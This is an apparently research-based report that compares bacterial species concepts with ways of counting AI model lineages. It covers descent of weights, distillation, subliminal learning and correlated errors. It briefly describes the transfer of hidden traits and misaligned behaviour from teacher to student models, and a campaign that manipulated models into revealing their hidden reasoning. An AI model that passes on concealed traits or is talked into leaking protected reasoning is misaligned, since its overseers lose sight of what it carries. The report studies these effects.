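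A species definition can leave out many of the genes its members carry. A typical strain of *E. coli* has about 5,000 genes, about 3,000 of which occur in nearly all strains. Biologists found about 90,000 different genes across the first 2,000 or so sequenced strains. A definition based on the shared core therefore ignores around 40% of the genes in a typical cell. Some strains of the same named species share only 60% of their genes, which is more typical of two species in the same genus.

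Even one criterion can put a single cell in two species. Doolittle credits Jeffrey Lawrence with noticing that a bacterium may acquire a stretch of DNA from a distant species and then keep recombining with that species along that stretch, because the sequences match there. The rest of its chromosome recombines with its close relatives. If species are groups that recombine, the cell belongs to the distant species along that stretch and to its relatives' species elsewhere. Splits can also be very slow. *E. coli* and *Salmonella* began to separate about 70 million years ago, and parts of their chromosomes still haven't finished separating.

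The number of species in a well-studied group can thus vary severalfold. Millán-Aguiñaga, Chavarria and colleagues (2017), in *Phylogenomic Insight into Salinispora (Bacteria, Actinobacteria) Species Designations*, examined 119 strains of *Salinispora*, a marine bacterium in which taxonomists had named three species. The 95% rule gave as many as ten, and a stricter rule that also considers how much of two genomes can be aligned added two more.

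In *‘Species’ Begone?*, the philosopher of biology Marc Ereshefsky draws the pluralist conclusion that the question "What is a bacterial species?" has too many answers rather than none. *Evolution of microbes and viruses* argues, more radically, that the notion of a species doesn't apply to bacteria at all, because they live in webs of gene exchange without isolated populations.

### Ecotypes

Frederick Cohan, a microbiologist who is not a pluralist, thinks bacteria have real species but that bacteriologists have been looking for them at the wrong level. His unit is the ecotype, a set of strains that live in about the same way, so that a better-adapted mutant from the set drives all the others to extinction but can't displace strains outside it.

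The idea goes back to a laboratory experiment. *Periodic Selection and Ecological Diversity in Bacteria* describes a modern version, in which researchers grew *E. coli* from a single cell and tracked the share of cells resistant to a certain virus. Mutation slowly raised the share for fifty generations or more. Then the share crashed to zero, and the cycle began again. Each crash came when a fitter mutant arose among the non-resistant majority and its descendants replaced all the other cells, wiping out the accumulated diversity.

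Recombination could preserve some of that diversity by moving the useful mutation into other cells, or other cells' DNA into the mutant's descendants, but the mutant usually takes over too quickly. In a population of a billion, a mutant with a 10% advantage takes over in roughly 400 generations. *Neisseria meningitidis*, which recombines more than most bacteria, replaces a given stretch of 450 DNA letters in only about one in a million cells per generation. Cohan's simulations suggest that such a takeover leaves at most 0.2% of the earlier diversity within the ecotype.

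A named species typically contains dozens of ecotypes. *The molecular dimension of microbial species* reports 22 probable ecotypes in one group of *Synechococcus* and 24 in another, both from a microbial mat in one Yellowstone hot spring. Birzu and colleagues assigned nearly all the *Synechococcus* cells in their Yellowstone samples to just two species. The ecotype counts also depend on a choice, because the software can divide the same sequences finely or conservatively. The count of 22 came from the fine setting and the count of 24 from the conservative one.

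Ecotype boundaries can also differ from those drawn by the other criteria. *Recombination Does Not Hinder Formation or Detection of Ecological Species of Synechococcus* tested whether populations can diverge ecologically while they are still so alike that nothing reduces recombination between them. As its title indicates, they can, so one exchanging group can contain several ecotypes. One ecotype can also contain several genetic clusters. If it lives on two continents, a mutant on one never meets its competitors on the other, and the two populations become genetically distinct while still living in the same way.

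Clear examples from nature of one genome taking over a population are scarce. Doolittle cites as the most persuasive a green sulphur bacterium in a Wisconsin lake, where one genome replaced the diversity around it during nine years of sampling. Kumar and colleagues doubt that such takeovers can purge diversity within their five clusters, since none of the clusters corresponds to a single way of life.

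An AI ecotype would be a set of models that compete for the same work, so that a better one takes the others' users. Ancestry wouldn't matter. Llama 3.2-3B, with about 3 billion weights, hardly competes with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion and needs a server, but DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model might well compete with an unrelated model of the same size. The comparison with bacteria fails on extinction, because a model that loses its users often stays on Hugging Face, where anybody can still build on it.

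### Several right answers, or none

DeepSeek's distilled model can correctly be called a Qwen or a DeepSeek, depending on what you mean. Its weights descend from Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek trained and published it. Neither fact is vague, and they don't conflict.

In other cases, there is no correct answer even after everyone agrees on a criterion. If a model's lineage depends on where most of its weights came from, no further investigation would settle where an evenly split model belongs. Similarly, Doolittle says that microbiologists could agree to define species as clusters of similar genomes, but there would still be "no fact of the matter" about how tight a cluster has to be. They would have to negotiate a cut-off, and some bacteria might not fit into any species.

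Both cases differ from cases where we simply don't know the facts. Huawei, for example, either did or didn't start Pangu from Alibaba's weights, and a pluralist has no reason to say that the answer depends on one's point of view.

Pluralism about the word "lineage" is also compatible with the groups being real. Ereshefsky distinguishes the species *category*, the supposed general kind to which humans, dogs and *E. coli* all belong, from species *taxa*, which are the particular groups. He accepts that *Homo sapiens* exists but doubts that the category does, because different things hold different groups together. Likewise, Qwen2.5-32B and its fine-tunes are a real group, held together by copied weights, whether or not "lineage" names a single kind of thing.

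Ereshefsky's early work suggested that biologists should stop using the word "species" if the category doesn't exist, a view called eliminative pluralism. In *'Species' Begone?*, however, he calls dropping the word from microbiology hasty. Brigandt, in *Species Pluralism Does Not Imply Species Eliminativism*, accepts that there are several legitimate species concepts but would keep the general one because it guides research. Doolittle thinks biologists can study how clusters form without deciding which clusters are species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Aaron Novick nevertheless later defended the general concept as a way to organize that study.

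A common complaint about pluralism is that it lets anything count. The philosopher John Dupré even accepts groupings that matter only to cooks. Other pluralists reply that a concept has to meet ordinary scientific standards, such as supporting testable claims. This seems a good rule for AI models too. It would allow grouping them by descent of weights, which helps predict which ones will merge, but not by the first letter of their names.

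But people may also choose a criterion for its consequences. Some conservation biologists prefer to define species by interbreeding because defining them by ancestry yields many more species, and protecting them all would spread limited money too thinly. An AI company could similarly have reason to prefer a count of lineages that makes it look independent or makes its market look competitive.

### When the criteria agree

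The best reply to pluralism is that different criteria often identify the same groups. Conrad and colleagues shaded some salt ponds in Mallorca, diluted others with seawater, and tracked *Salinibacter ruber* for about a month. Genomes from the same cluster rose and fell in abundance together more closely than genomes from different clusters, which suggests that they live in similar ways. Members of a cluster also recombined across the whole genome, which changed their sequences at least twice as much as mutation did. The researchers found the same combination in *E. coli*. If ecology and recombination generally work together, classifying by either one will often give the same groups.

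Conflicting genes may also matter less than pluralists suggest. In *Salinispora*, 635 of the 2,362 core genes that Millán-Aguiñaga and colleagues used had trees that misplaced at least one strain at the species level. Yet the individual conflicts largely cancelled out when genes were combined, because a tree built only from genes with signs of recombination and a tree built only from the remaining genes both showed the same three named species and separated the ten candidate species.

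Groups with blurred borders can still be real. *What Is Speciation?* describes mosquito species that have exchanged nearly all of their genomes except a small part, mostly on the X chromosome, and still form clear clusters. Hanage, discussing the mosaic strains of *Neisseria*, argues that a species definition is a practical rule for classifying organisms, and that a few intermediate strains don't undermine it, even if biologists never agree on a theory of what species are.

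Doolittle probably concedes too much in a footnote, where he says the 90,000-genome survey conflicts with his argument. In that survey, 99.8% of pairs fell outside the range between 83% and 95% identity, which he calls "an overwhelming preponderance". But that range was even emptier in Murray and colleagues' simulation without species borders, so the figure isn't evidence against him. The results from salt ponds and oceans are better evidence, and they do suggest that tight clusters are common. They don't refute his narrower claim that not every bacterium has to belong to one.

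This reply carries over to AI only in part. Criteria agree in bacteria because their causes are connected. Cells that live together meet more often, recombine more and so stay similar. Similarly, models fine-tuned from the same parent are easier to average because they inherit the order of its neurons. But neither descent nor ease of averaging is tied to the company that publishes a model or to the source of its training text.

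### Eight models, counted four ways

The table applies each criterion to eight well-known models to show how much the results differ. Seven of them appeared earlier: Llama 2-70B, Miqu-70B, Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The eighth is Olmo 3 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its training data and code. Models with the same entry in a column count as one lineage under that column's criterion.

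| Model | Descent of weights | Developer | Direct averaging | Weights or known training on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | A | Meta | A | A |
| Miqu-70B | A | Mistral | A | A |
| Llama 3.1-8B | B | Meta | B | B |
| Llama 3.2-3B | B | Meta | C | B |
| Qwen2.5-32B | C | Alibaba | D | C |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | C | DeepSeek | D | C |
| DeepSeek-R1 | D | DeepSeek | E | C |
| Olmo 3 32B | E | Allen Institute | F | D |
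| **Groups** | **5** | **5** | **6** | **4 at most** |

Counting by *descent of weights* gives five groups. Zhu and colleagues confirmed from the weights that Miqu derives from Llama 2-70B and traced the layers of Llama 3.2-3B back to Llama 3.1-8B. DeepSeek documents that its distilled model started from Qwen2.5-32B. The count assumes that each group began from a separate set of random weights, so it would fall if someone found a hidden link between groups.

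Grouping by *developer* also gives five lineages, but the agreement is a coincidence. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, grouping by descent puts three together and grouping by developer puts four together. The only pair they share is Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.2-3B. Two people could therefore agree that there are five lineages but disagree about most of the pairs that belong together.

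*Direct averaging* separates that pair. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that Meta pruned the smaller model, which has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer. The larger one has 14,336, so about 43% of its neurons in each of these layers have no counterpart to average with. The other two related pairs match in design and size, so an engineer could average the models in each pair, and the result would probably work because they share ancestry. But long further training can make related models harder to merge. If both averages failed, each model would be its own lineage, for a total of eight.

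The last column groups two models together if one contains weights copied from the other or was trained on its output. DeepSeek-R1 generated most of the training text for the distilled Qwen model, so R1 joins the Qwen group, which leaves four groups. Four is a maximum, because developers don't disclose everything and a newly discovered link can merge groups but not split them. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) used an AI agent to trace such links through public documents, and describes its count as a lower bound on the real number.

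### Chains of weak links

Olmo 3 looks isolated in the table only because the table leaves out Qwen3-32B, a newer Alibaba model. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B wrote answers for one stage of Olmo 3's training and graded answers in another. If Alibaba used any Qwen2.5 model to prepare text for Qwen3, and the rule allows such intermediate steps, Olmo 3 belongs in the same group as Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

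Adding a model can therefore reduce the number of lineages, even when the original eight models stay the same. DeepSeek also trained Llama 3.1-8B on text generated by R1. Including that distilled Llama as a ninth model connects Meta's two Llama 3 models to the Qwen and DeepSeek group, and the maximum count falls from four to three.

Text on the web may connect the remaining groups. The pages that trained R1's base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3 probably learned from similar pages. If any influence through data counts, they all belong to one group through OpenAI, although none of the eight is an OpenAI model. Llama 2-70B, the oldest, may have been trained on little of this text, so it and Miqu could remain a second group. One more link between the two groups would join them.

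Collapse of this kind is normal in networks. Suppose that links fall at random among a large number of models, and that each model has $c$ links on average. The share $S$ of all models that ends up in the largest connected group then satisfies

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}.$$

If $c$ is 1 or less, the only solution is zero, meaning that no group holds a noticeable share of the models. With an average of 1.5 links, the largest group holds 58% of them, with two links 80%, and with three links 94%. Real links aren't random, but popular teachers probably make the largest group even larger, since each one joins all its students into a single group.

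Biologists faced this problem decades ago. Leigh Van Valen coined the word "multispecies" for a set of species that live in the same places and exchange genes, and suggested that the whole family that *E. coli* belongs to might be one. *What Is Speciation?* says it would not be absurd to treat all bacteria, or even all life on Earth, as a multispecies. The paper would still recognize two species if a statistical test can assign individuals to separate clusters, and one if it can't.

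The equivalent for AI models is to give each pair of models $i$ and $j$ a connection strength $s_{ij}$, ignore connections weaker than a threshold $t$, and count the groups that remain. Three of the table's columns apply this rule at different thresholds. Requiring weights similar enough to be averaged together gives six groups, requiring copied weights gives five, and accepting deliberate training on another model's output gives at most four. Accepting any trace of another model's text probably gives two or fewer. Only the count by developer does not fit this scale, because it groups models that the other rules separate.

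Any such scale depends on how one measures strength. R1's influence on the distilled Qwen model is tiny as a share of training text. Even if R1's 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would total 8 billion tokens, while base models of this kind learn from many trillions. A threshold of 1% would remove the link and bring the count back to five. But the link looks strong if one measures its effect on behaviour, since training on those examples made an ordinary base model good at competition mathematics.

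A threshold also restores separate groups only if few connections are of intermediate strength. For example, an engineer could take two fine-tunes of one base, X and Y, and make nine merges of them in 10% steps, from 90% X and 10% Y to 10% X and 90% Y. If the strength of a connection is the overlap in these proportions, each of the eleven models has a 90% connection to its neighbours, while X and Y have no overlap. A threshold of 90% or lower puts all eleven models in one group and a higher one puts each in its own group, so no threshold produces two groups.

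Zoologists call this pattern a ring species: a circle of populations in which neighbours can interbreed but those at the two ends cannot. We could require *every* pair in a group to be closely connected, which would put X and Y in separate groups. But we would then have to divide the series somewhere, with no reason to prefer one place over another.

### What "many lineages coexist" has to specify

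The statement that many AI lineages coexist is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies a criterion and a threshold. Readers can't tell from the number alone which criterion the speaker used, as the two counts of five show. Changing the threshold can reduce the count for these eight models from six to two or fewer.

The choice of which models to survey matters as much. Surveys of base models, of everything on Hugging Face and of the models that people actually use would give different counts, though the ninth model above shows that a larger survey doesn't always find more lineages. Names don't reliably show which models a survey includes. Adhikesaven and colleagues warn that "Olmo 3 32B" can refer to several different releases. The links to Qwen3 come from late stages of training, so they apply to the finished assistants and not to the base model.

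Finally, the claim needs a date because new models can change the count. The models in the table that existed at the end of 2024 formed three lineages by descent of weights. DeepSeek-R1 raised the number to four in January 2025, and Olmo 3 raised it to five that November. If training on another model's output also counts as descent, R1 didn't add a lineage, because its distilled student was released at the same time and linked it to Qwen. Lineages can change even when the list of names stays the same, since DeepSeek released a new version of R1 in May 2025 that may have learned from a different teacher.

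## Whether distillation joins two lineages

Under descent of weights, a student never joins its teacher's lineage, because no weights pass between them. Under similarity, the student joins if it ends up enough like the teacher. The disagreement matters because developers very often train models on other models' output, and the students sometimes pick up more than the skills their developers wanted.

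### How common inheritance through data is

Adhikesaven and colleagues traced Olmo 3's links to Qwen3 with ModSleuth, an AI agent that reads the technical reports, model pages and training code for a release, lists every model and dataset that contributed, then repeats the process for each one. They distinguish two kinds of dependency. A direct dependency affects the final weights, such as a model whose weights the developer copied, a dataset, a model that wrote or filtered part of a dataset, or the data behind the filter. An indirect dependency influenced the developers' decisions without entering training, such as a model they used for evaluation or a method they adopted from earlier work. General citations and competing models in a benchmark table don't count as dependencies.

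They applied ModSleuth to four releases with unusually full documentation: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI, Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. Another AI model then checked each link against the cited documents and confirmed 1,654 of them.

| Kind of link | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a dataset | 813 | 49.2% |
| Generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data | 350 | 21.2% |
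| Copying weights | 28 | 1.7% |
| Evaluation and trial runs (indirect) | 360 | 21.8% |
| Methods adopted from earlier work (indirect) | 103 | 6.2% |

At least 319 of the 350 data-processing links lead back to a model rather than to another dataset. Models therefore shaped these releases through data at least eleven times as often as through copied weights. However, the table doesn't show how much each link contributed. A weight link can copy billions of parameters, while a data link may only mean that a model filtered out some pages. The four releases are also unlike most models on Hugging Face, which are derivatives of a few originals.

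Some of the links are remote. Meta's Llama-3-70B rated texts for their educational value, and developers trained a small classifier on those ratings. The classifier helped select mathematical web pages for a dataset called FineMath, on which Hugging Face trained SmolLM3. SmolLM3 received no weights or text from Llama by this route, but Llama's ratings influenced which pages it was trained on. The longest chains have eight steps, and the developers of the models concerned had not known about some of the links.

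DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the distilled model from the start of this report, was one of three models that generated problems and solutions for a mathematics dataset. Nvidia used that dataset to train Nemotron 3 models. If descent is traced through training data, those Nvidia models descend from the distilled model and, through it, from DeepSeek-R1.

Between 75% and 82% of each release's links lead outside the organisation that made it. A few model families supply much of this inheritance. Through one-step training links alone, Qwen models contributed to 167 of the models and datasets that ModSleuth traced, Llama models to 157, DeepSeek models to 81 and GPT-4 to 65.

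ModSleuth can only find links that developers declare. DR Tulu's main paper names OpenAI's models as the source of its training data. Its appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, a tool whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Adhikesaven and colleagues could trace that link because the Allen Institute published so much. If a company published nothing about its data, its models would appear to have no teachers.

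Some developers say they avoid deliberate distillation. In its June report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) states the design principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", arguing that distilled intelligence comes faster but is less steerable. Developers presumably find it much harder to avoid training on the AI-written text that is now common on the web.

### A preference hidden in numbers

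A developer who distils a model usually wants a particular skill, such as solving mathematics problems. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that other traits can come along with training text that has nothing to do with them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, use a typical version of the experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and think about them all the time.
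2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They train a student on these lists. The student is a copy of the same original model, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than it did before.

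Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for why this can happen when the teacher and student share an initialization. A simplified version starts with two copies of a model with weights $\theta_0$. One small step of training towards the trait changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. For an input $x$ such as a list of numbers, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ records how strongly each weight affects the output. If the student takes one step towards matching the teacher's output, its weights change by

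$$\delta = \eta\, J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta^\top \delta = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. Since $\Delta$ was the direction that strengthened the trait, a small step by the student either strengthens it too or leaves it unchanged.

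A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the question about animals is the input $(1, 2)$, and the question about numbers is $(1, 0)$. One step of training on the animal question changes the teacher's weights by $(1, 2)$, which raises its answer about animals by 5 and, as a side effect, its answer about numbers by 1. The student matches the new answer about numbers by changing its weights by $(1, 0)$. This also raises its answer about animals by 1, a fifth of the teacher's increase, without any training on animals.

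The argument doesn't extend to a student from another initialization, because in a large network the same numbered weight would have a different function. But it proves only that a shared initialization is sufficient for transfer. The idea that it is also necessary came from experiments in which Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that began from different random weights. If that were always so, hidden traits would pass only between models with a shared initialization, and a test for shared initialization would also show which models could have received them.

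Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, offer an explanation for the role of initialization. The link between a love of cats and certain numbers might be an accident of one model's weights, which only related models would share. The link could instead be meaningful. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, and any model that had read the same books could pick up the link. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should blur meaningful associations but add accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which favours the accidental explanation. They conclude that a shared initialization is required, but later experiments contradict that.

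### Transfer between unrelated models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) reports transfer between models with no shared initialization. The researchers used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, whose members differ in controlled ways. For example, two models may share their starting weights but not the order of their training data, or the reverse. The researchers had to retrain two of the Pythia models because they discovered that the published versions had the same starting weights, which were supposed to be different.

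Each teacher was trained to name a certain animal and then generated numbers, which were used to train students. Each student was compared with control students trained on numbers from a model without a preference for that animal. The gains below are percentage-point increases in the probability that the student names the animal.

| Teacher and student | Runs above all controls | Median gain in those runs |
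|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initialization, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initialization, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |

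The medians cover only students that named the animal with a higher probability than every control. For the least related Pythia models, 81% of runs did not meet this condition, so the typical gain across all runs was below 0.8 points and may have been zero. There was still a real effect among these models, since Tang and colleagues counted 5,010 students that exceeded every control, and chance alone would produce more than 586 only one time in twenty. Transfer also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes, and in both directions between Pythia and OLMo.

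In Pythia, the gain falls steadily as the models become less related, much as recombination between bacteria falls with divergence. OLMo doesn't show the same ranking, since models that shared only their training text had a higher median than models that shared only their initialization. In both families, the big difference is between pairs that share a finished base model and all other pairs. This is evidence against the view that initialization defines a lineage. Under that view, two OLMo models that start from the same random weights and then train on different text would belong to one lineage, yet they passed on a preference no better than unrelated models did.

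The study has limits. The main Pythia model has only 160 million weights, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability declined. The OLMo students lost almost none of this ability, so their results are a better guide to ordinary distillation.

It is unclear why unrelated models would connect the same numbers with the same animal. Part of the signal is in the number frequencies. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that matched only how often each number appeared. For students with the same base as the teacher, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo.

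A different method, on-policy distillation, gave related models no consistent advantage. The student writes the text itself and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on it. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference from the teacher built on a different model than from one built on its own base model. Much of this signal was fairly explicit, because the teacher's probabilities covered animal names even when the text mentioned none. When the researchers excluded those names, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

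Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. Whether two models share a lineage doesn't depend on which is the teacher, so ease of transfer can't by itself settle the question.

### Is the effect an artifact?

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is an artifact of training LoRA adapters instead of the whole model. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect depended on the adapter's rank, which sets its number of parameters. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. Larger adapters weakened the effect, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights.

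The effect also depended on the wording around the question. The untrained model named wolves 8.9% of the time. One student named them 50.4% of the time when the question came with the system prompt used in training, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen, and 12.9% of the time without that prompt. For cats and eagles, the researchers could recover most of the effect by switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen".

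Their results conflict with other studies on two points:

- *Training all the weights.* Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia-160M without any adapter, which contradicts the claim that the effect needs one. It doesn't show that the effect is common under full training in larger chat models like the one that Nief and colleagues tested.
- *Llama 3.1.* Nief and colleagues found no effect in this model. Hadley and Gultepe found a very strong one, with students naming the target animal almost every time. They trained on 30,000 lists instead of 10,000 and searched for the best training settings first, so the earlier failure was probably due to the settings.

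Calling the effect an artifact is therefore too strong. But Nief and colleagues are right that it is fragile, and a developer who distils a model for its mathematical ability can't assume that the new model will also inherit its quirks.

### Values, refusals and errors

Even when distillation passes something on to a student, it may not be the trait that the teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one preference at a time from lists of 30 cities, animals or colours, and measured how much more likely the student became to name each item on the list. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other item gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's item gained the most in about a quarter of cases, compared with one in thirty expected by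 chance. Students seem to acquire a general leaning more reliably than a specific preference. All of these students shared a base model with their teacher, so students with a different base may copy preferences even less precisely.

Distillation can also copy internal changes as well as behaviour. Hadley and Gultepe gave some teachers a preference by steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal signals at one layer. Students of these teachers learned to make a similar addition at the same layer, although they were trained only on lists of numbers. Students of teachers that had received a written instruction instead did not show this pattern. In this experiment too, each student shared a base with its teacher.

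A preference for owls is harmless, and researchers study such preferences because they are easy to measure. For counting lineages, it would be more useful to know how far students copy their teachers' values, refusals and errors. Few studies seem to have measured this directly, though some results come close. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose after filtering. They also cite Askin and colleagues, who used on-policy distillation to study how misaligned behaviour passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong cite work by Behrens and Zdeborová showing that a student can pick up information about examples its teacher memorized, even if the student never saw them.

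None of this gives a figure comparable to the benchmark scores for skills. A test for refusals would not be hard to design. Researchers could take two teachers that refuse different requests, train a separate copy of the same base model on harmless answers from each, and check whether each copy's refusals became more like its own teacher's.

Errors may pass from teacher to student less easily than skills, because developers try to remove them. DeepSeek, for example, discarded R1's incorrect reasoning examples. This filtering removes visible mistakes on questions with a checkable answer, but not biases in how the teacher approaches problems or mistakes on questions that can't be checked automatically.

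### Chinese models and American teachers

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026, when American officials and companies accused Chinese laboratories of building their models on the output of American ones. Some of this training is publicly documented. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

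The accusations against leading Chinese models are harder to verify. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation, shortly after its model Kimi K3 attracted attention. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's output (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

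OpenAI made a more specific accusation on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation to extract its models' protected reasoning, which the models produce before their final answers and OpenAI hides from users. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning rather than breaking into a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July. Kimi K3 was already public that month, so this campaign can't explain much of its ability, although earlier ones might.

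In late October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on the output of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) identifies the student models as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports that the allegations rest largely on anonymous sources and statements by American companies, with no public technical evidence.

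DeepSeek released its model on 17 October, about six weeks after Astra came out. That is long enough to fine-tune an existing model on Astra's answers but probably too short to train a new base model on them. If the report is true, then, DeepSeek probably used Astra's answers late in training, on weights it already had. Tests for shared initialization couldn't confirm this, because they can't detect training on another model's text.

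Estimates of how much ability Chinese models gained through distillation are vague and contradictory. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave a number. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

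*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes borrowing in the other direction, by prominent American developers who build products on Chinese open models. If lineage is defined by descent of weights, an American product that runs on a fine-tuned Chinese model belongs to a Chinese lineage, while a Chinese model trained on Astra's answers remains separate from OpenAI's lineage.

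### How much distillation would make one lineage?

DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model shows that the share of training text that came from the teacher is a poor guide to the teacher's influence. Comparing the student with the teacher's own fine-tunes would be better. If the student resembles the teacher as closely as those fine-tunes do, including in ways the developer never tried to teach, there is little reason to count it separately when the aim is to find models that behave alike.

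Ordinary distillation on text probably falls well short of that. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the median gain for the least related models, as a share of the gain for models with the same base, was about 2% in Pythia and about 26% in OLMo. Both figures overstate the gain for the least related models, because the medians exclude many more of their unsuccessful runs. On-policy distillation comes closer, since related models had no consistent advantage, but the evidence covers only a few simple preferences in fairly small models.

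The case for a single lineage is strongest when a student starts from random weights and learns throughout its training to match one teacher's probabilities. In 2024, Google's Gemma team described training smaller models on a larger model's probabilities. Such a student has no other parent, and I would count it in its teacher's lineage even though a test of their weights would show no relation. Olmo 3 is at the other extreme, because ModSleuth found 90 links from it to models outside the Allen Institute, so the case for grouping it with any single teacher is weak.

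DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model falls in between, since there is no evidence that it took on R1's values or refusals along with R1's skill in mathematics. Biologists still classify farm strains of *Campylobacter coli* as *C. coli* despite their foreign DNA. By the same reasoning, the distilled model is still a Qwen, though it acquired an important ability from DeepSeek, and a count of lineages should record that link without merging the two families.

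Links through data should also count for less when they are indirect. A fine-tune of a fine-tune still carries clear traces of the original weights, but an accidental preference is likely to fade as it passes from one student to the next. If each student kept 26% of its teacher's preference, the second student in a chain would have about 7% of the original preference and the fourth less than 0.5%. Skills needn't fade this way, because developers check for them at every step and discard answers that don't show them. Two models at opposite ends of a long chain may therefore share skills, such as a method of solving equations, but very little else.

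## Whether related models make the same mistakes

Counting lineages helps estimate the number of independent systems only if models from the same lineage make the same mistakes more often than models from different lineages. Copies of a single model do make the same mistakes. For models that aren't copies, belonging to the same family increases the overlap surprisingly little, because models from different developers already share many of their errors.

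### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor test of whether they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions).

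Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. When two real models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

The researchers then used regression, which estimates the effect of one feature while holding the others fixed, to find out which pairs of models agreed most. The last row below is the sum of their estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

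| Feature of the pair | Added agreement, Hugging Face | Added agreement, Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Same architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Both well above average in accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

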